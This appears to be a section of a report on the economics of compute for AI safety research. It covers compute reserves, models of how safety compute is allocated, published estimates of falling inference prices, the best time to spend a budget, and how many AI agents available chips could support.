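The cost of a compute reserve depends on its size and on what happens to unused hours. In the invented case at the start of this section, the manager's choice produced $9,500 of value. Reserving 100 GPU-hours for safety would let the study run and lower that total by $100, or about 1%. If the manager had undervalued the study by more than $1 per GPU-hour, the reserve would raise the total. Reserving 300 hours when the team has only that study to run would leave 200 hours idle and lower the total by $1,700, or 18%. Returning unused hours to the common pool would reduce the loss to $100, but it would also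 give the team a reason to fill its hours with poor experiments.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of one AI company that divides a growing stock of compute among capabilities research, customers and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of a catastrophe later. A regulator tries to minimize that risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any advance in capabilities may be delayed.

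Gan tested rules with a constant safety share and found that a regulator loses little by fixing the share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities. This supports a reserve for pure safety research, but is less reassuring about safety research that also advances capabilities, which may be a large part of the total. It doesn't show that a constant share is the best rule, and under the model's main assumptions, when safety compute comes from customers, the regulator should take more of it early on.

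Gan also asks who should give up the chips for safety research, which public proposals often leave vague. Taking them from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capabilities research delays each advance, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but keeps the company at each risky level for longer and makes customers wait for better models. The better choice depends on how much customers gain once the period of rapid progress ends. If they gain a lot, delay is a large loss and all the chips should come from customers. If they gain less, some should come from capabilities research too.

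In the main version of the model, customer-funded safety research, with more of it early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from a lower starting risk of 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The starting risks are assumed, as is the rate at which compute produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. If the assumed rate is too high, as it would be where checking the work limits progress more than chips do, extra compute would improve safety much less than the model predicts.

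## Estimating when a costly capability becomes affordable

A job that is too expensive for a team today may be cheap in two years, because the constant-capability price has been falling quickly. This is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance on a given date. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of the first AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000.

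Let C be the cost of a job today, B the amount the team can pay, and r the factor by which the price falls each year. After t years the job costs C/r^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(C/B)/ln(r)

If the team can pay $500, C/B is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. If the cost falls tenfold each year, ln(r) is about 2.3 and the wait is 2 years. If it falls fivefold each year, the wait is 2.9 years.

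Doubling the budget to $1,000 shortens the wait by only four or five months, and a twofold error in the starting cost changes it by the same amount. An error in r matters more. If the price fell 1.7-fold a year, one of the published estimates, the wait would be about nine years.

The formula also needs a correction for the part of the cost that doesn't fall. If that part is F, the wait becomes:

t = ln((C − F)/(B − F))/ln(r)

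Suppose the $50,000 includes two hours of checking by a researcher at $150 an hour. That leaves $200 of the $500 budget for everything else, and the wait grows to 2.4 years if the other costs fall tenfold a year, or 3.4 years if they fall fivefold. If checking takes four hours, it costs $600 and the job never fits the budget.

The clock starts only when some model can do the job at all. Until then there is no C to put in the formula.

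### Why the price of a fixed ability falls

Once a frontier model writes good reasoning for some kind of problem, developers can train a smaller model on that output, a technique known as distillation. The smaller model needs less computation per token. Developers also train models to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

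Better serving software also cuts the cost of each token. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods compress the stored form of text that the model has already processed.

Newer chips add to this, and they may have helped agents more than other uses. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of stored history and about 1,000 new ones, so memory matters a lot. By this index, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as the older H200, but the next chip, the VR200, should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. These figures are per chip, not per dollar,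 and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They compared all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and host, so competition between hosts pushes prices close to cost. They treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress and any extra fall across all models as the effect of competition. Then they divided out the falling cost of hardware. The table gives the resulting yearly factors for GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and for a set of contest mathematics problems.

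| Cause | Science questions | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware row depends on how one source is interpreted. Gundlach and colleagues took it to show that costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the source's title refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would move about a tenth from the second row to the first.

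The competition row does not apply to a safety team inside an AI company, because the company pays for the chips rather than the list price. Without that row, both columns give a yearly factor of about 4.6, so a hundredfold fall in cost takes three years. Even this estimate assumes that the opportunity cost of a chip-hour stays constant.

### Whether inference is a lasting burden

Ord's hourly rates for agents suggested that new models were getting expensive to run, and he has also argued that this expense will last. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which he thinks helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use.

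His estimate of how little the training itself adds comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. A hundred times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the slope. Matching the gain from inference through training alone would therefore take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the charts have few points, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope.

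FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on it. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell to roughly a third in eight months.

At that pace, costs fall about fivefold a year, the bottom of the 5–10x range that Epoch AI gives as a very rough general trend. The $50,000 job would fall to $500 in two years only at 10x a year, which Epoch AI presents as the most aggressive case.

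Epoch AI adds three caveats. Models may need some minimum size to be capable agents, which would slow the fall. Distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle. Brittleness is a particular worry for alignment research, where many tasks are unlike the examples the small model learned from.

Ord and Epoch AI partly answer different questions. The price of a given capability will fall over time, but a buyer who wants the best available capability every year may keep paying as much as before, or more.

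### Why the measures of falling prices disagree

An earlier Epoch AI study (2025) tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached a given benchmark score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the results as a 9- to 900-fold fall in price per year, depending on the score. Price per token makes newer models look cheaper to use than they are, because many of them write far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI now says the study isn't ideal evidence, partly for that reason.

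Gundlach and colleagues multiplied prices by the tokens actually used, which gives the cost of a whole benchmark run. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted this equation for each benchmark:

ln(cost of run) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × (years elapsed)

The yearly factor, e^(−c), is how many times cheaper it becomes each year to reach the same score. It was 5.3 for the science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 for contest mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen. These estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. With every model included, the factors were 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

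Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2026 with five benchmarks and data from 2023 onwards. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that they found costs falling 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a score of about 81% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

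Costs fall faster for newer abilities. On average, they fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given level of ability, or about 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or less than fivefold a year. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a brand-new ability becomes a hundred times cheaper in about 1.4 years, while one that is already two years old takes another three years. The authors suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, though Pplware notes that they didn't test this.

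Zhu estimates a much slower price decline. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability rating per model, then fitted list prices per token against that rating and the month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold.

Most of the gap with the other studies probably comes from what Zhu was trying to measure. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, more like a consumer price index, while Epoch AI and Gundlach's team measured prices for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest models above a fixed capability, their price per token still fell just 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. Part of the remaining difference may come from the fall in tokens per task, which token prices don't include. Another part may come from the dates,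 since Zhu's main index does not fall between January and July 2026.

Leaked test questions could also be inflating all of these figures. Zhu found signs consistent with leakage in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested for it. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one method it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%.

Zhu's data do not settle whether the price of a completed task fell. The token counts per task come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu therefore says the data cannot test the 13-fold figure.

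| Measure | What it follows | Fall per year | Wait from $50,000 to $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's token prices (2025) | Cheapest token at a given score | 9x to 900x | 0.7 to 2.1 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest answer at a given score | 13x | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 5x to 10x | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath case | Two models with the same score | 5x | 2.8 years |
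| Zhu, constant capability | Average list price per token | 1.7x | 9 years |
| Zhu, same model throughout | That model's own list price | 1.07x | 66 years |

The last row explains much about the others. Developers seldom cut a model's price after release, so nearly all of the saving comes from replacing it. Zhu found that two months, February and September 2025, accounted for half of the total fall, largely because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. A team that switches models freely, on work that resembles a benchmark, can reasonably plan on a fivefold fall, but one that builds its tools around a single model and never changes it will get almost none of the saving, however long it waits. Nobody has measured the rate for work that has no score, which includes much of alignment research.

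### What happens to a team that needs the newest model

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by between 3 and 18 times a year on the same benchmarks, according to Gundlach and colleagues. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times more of it, the new record costs ten times as much. Holding the cost of a run constant removed about half of the apparent progress on the science questions, but much less on programming and contest mathematics.

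The constant-capability price is irrelevant to a team that studies the newest model, because next year the team will have to study a different model, with different capabilities, at a new launch price.

If the team needs a model only to do the work, last year's level of ability may be enough. Suppose the newest model has a half-life of 12 hours and costs $30 per hour of task length, while a model as good as last year's best has a half-life of four hours and now costs $3. Somebody checks every attempt, which takes a tenth of the task's length. The retry formula gives these costs per success:

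| Task length | Newest model | Last year's level | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $227 | $144 | $600 |
| 8 hours | $571 | $576 | $1,200 |
| 12 hours | $1,080 | $1,728 | $1,800 |
| 24 hours | $4,320 | $27,648 | $3,600 |

A model at the older capability level is better value on tasks shorter than about eight hours. It saves less than the tenfold price difference suggests, because it fails more often and someone has to check the failures. Beyond eight hours, its low price quickly stops helping.

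The team should get that ability from a recent small model rather than last year's model. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the lowest price for an old model sometimes rises, usually because low-cost hosts have stopped offering it. Developers also sell models slightly less capable than their best. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI #188* describes GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI markets as approaching the quality of its flagship, Astra, for much less money. Marketing is weak evidence, so a team would want to try both models on a few of its own tasks.

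Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a chip shortage would raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while ordinary users would move to smaller models. A team that studies frontier models would then have to compete with the buyers willing to pay the most.

### When the useful period is short

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the question of why a company would buy an AI service now if it will be much cheaper in a few months. Most companies would lose some business by waiting. For a safety team, waiting may make the results themselves less valuable. This would happen if AI can do useful alignment research for only a limited time before other systems become dangerous, and a result is worth more the earlier in that period it arrives.

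Let W be the length of the useful period in years, and let the value of a result be proportional to the time left when the team gets it. A team that waits t years before spending its budget buys r^t times as many results, each with W − t years of use, so it wants to make (W − t) × r^t as large as possible. The best moment is:

t = W − 1/ln(r)

The team should spend its money when 1/ln(r) years of the period remain, where r is the factor by which prices fall each year, or immediately if the period is already shorter than that. This means spending 5.2 months before the end if prices fall tenfold a year, 7.5 months before if they fall fivefold, and almost two years before at Zhu's rate.

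Suppose the period lasts a year, a study costs $5,000 now, and the team has $50,000. Spending everything today buys ten studies with 12 months of use each, or 120 study-months. If the cost falls tenfold per year, waiting about seven months buys 37 studies with five months of use each, or around 190 study-months. If it falls fivefold per year, the best wait is four and a half months, which yields about 14% more study-months than spending everything today. At Zhu's rate, any delay reduces the number of study-months.

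In practice, it is better to spend earlier than the formula suggests, because later studies build on earlier ones and people need time to learn what agents do badly. Nobody knows the length of the period, W, in advance either. A team that plans for a year and waits seven months to spend its budget gets nothing if the period lasts only six months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, shows how short the period could be. In its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), AI systems surpass the best human programmers in the first half of 2027, superhuman AI researchers arrive in the third quarter and superintelligence arrives in the fourth. Superhuman researchers are therefore the state of the art for about three months. If prices fall tenfold a year, they drop 44% in that time, and the $50,000 job still costs about $28,000. A team that expected such a schedule would have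 to budget for close to the launch price. The scenario is at the fast end of what forecasters expect, and a period of several years would make waiting much more attractive.

### How many agents the chips could run

Running the agents requires enough chips as well as a low price, and on current plans there should be enough. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an estimate of 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents running at the same time. The estimate is based on projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that the researchers converted these shipments into a number of GB300 chips, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

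If the agents ran without stopping, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. These figures don't measure useful work, and delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips unused.

There might not be enough paid work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute served customers at today's API prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At their current growth, the leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which at today's prices would use only 4 to 8% of the compute. Such a glut would help safety teams, since a manager with idle chips has little reason to refuse them compute. Demand has kept up so far, even though the capacity of the world's chips to run agents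 grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

How a company allocates its chips matters more to alignment research than the world's total compute. Dean forecasts that the leading company will have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, and will spend 6% of its share on running AI researchers and 35% on their experiments. Dean keeps the share for running researchers low because additional researchers would only wait for experiments. Experiments get 85% of the compute spent on the two combined, much as in METR's speedrun runs. Dean calls these shares a best guess, not an informed forecast.

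Applying the same shares to Epoch AI's range gives the leading company between 300,000 and 2 million AI researchers. Dean's estimates of 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 at the end of the year are within that range, though Dean assumed faster and, at first, much larger models. The number of copies could be higher, because Dean expected the world's stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

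Running agents faster further reduces the number a budget can buy. In one of Dean's calculations, a thousand specialised chips of the kind expected in 2027 can run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies work 30 times as quickly but together produce only 7% as many tokens, so each token takes about 15 times as much chip time. A team with a short useful period might well choose the fast copies, and its budget would then buy far fewer agents than the headline numbers.

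Dean gives alignment 3% of the company's internal compute. If that share also applies to the AI researchers, 9,000 to 60,000 of them would be working on alignment. At the lower figure, each member of a 200-person safety staff would have 45 agents running around the clock, or 1,080 agent-hours a day, compared with OpenAI's 24.8 per human workday. A staff member who spent eight hours a day checking the agents' work would have 27 seconds for each agent-hour.
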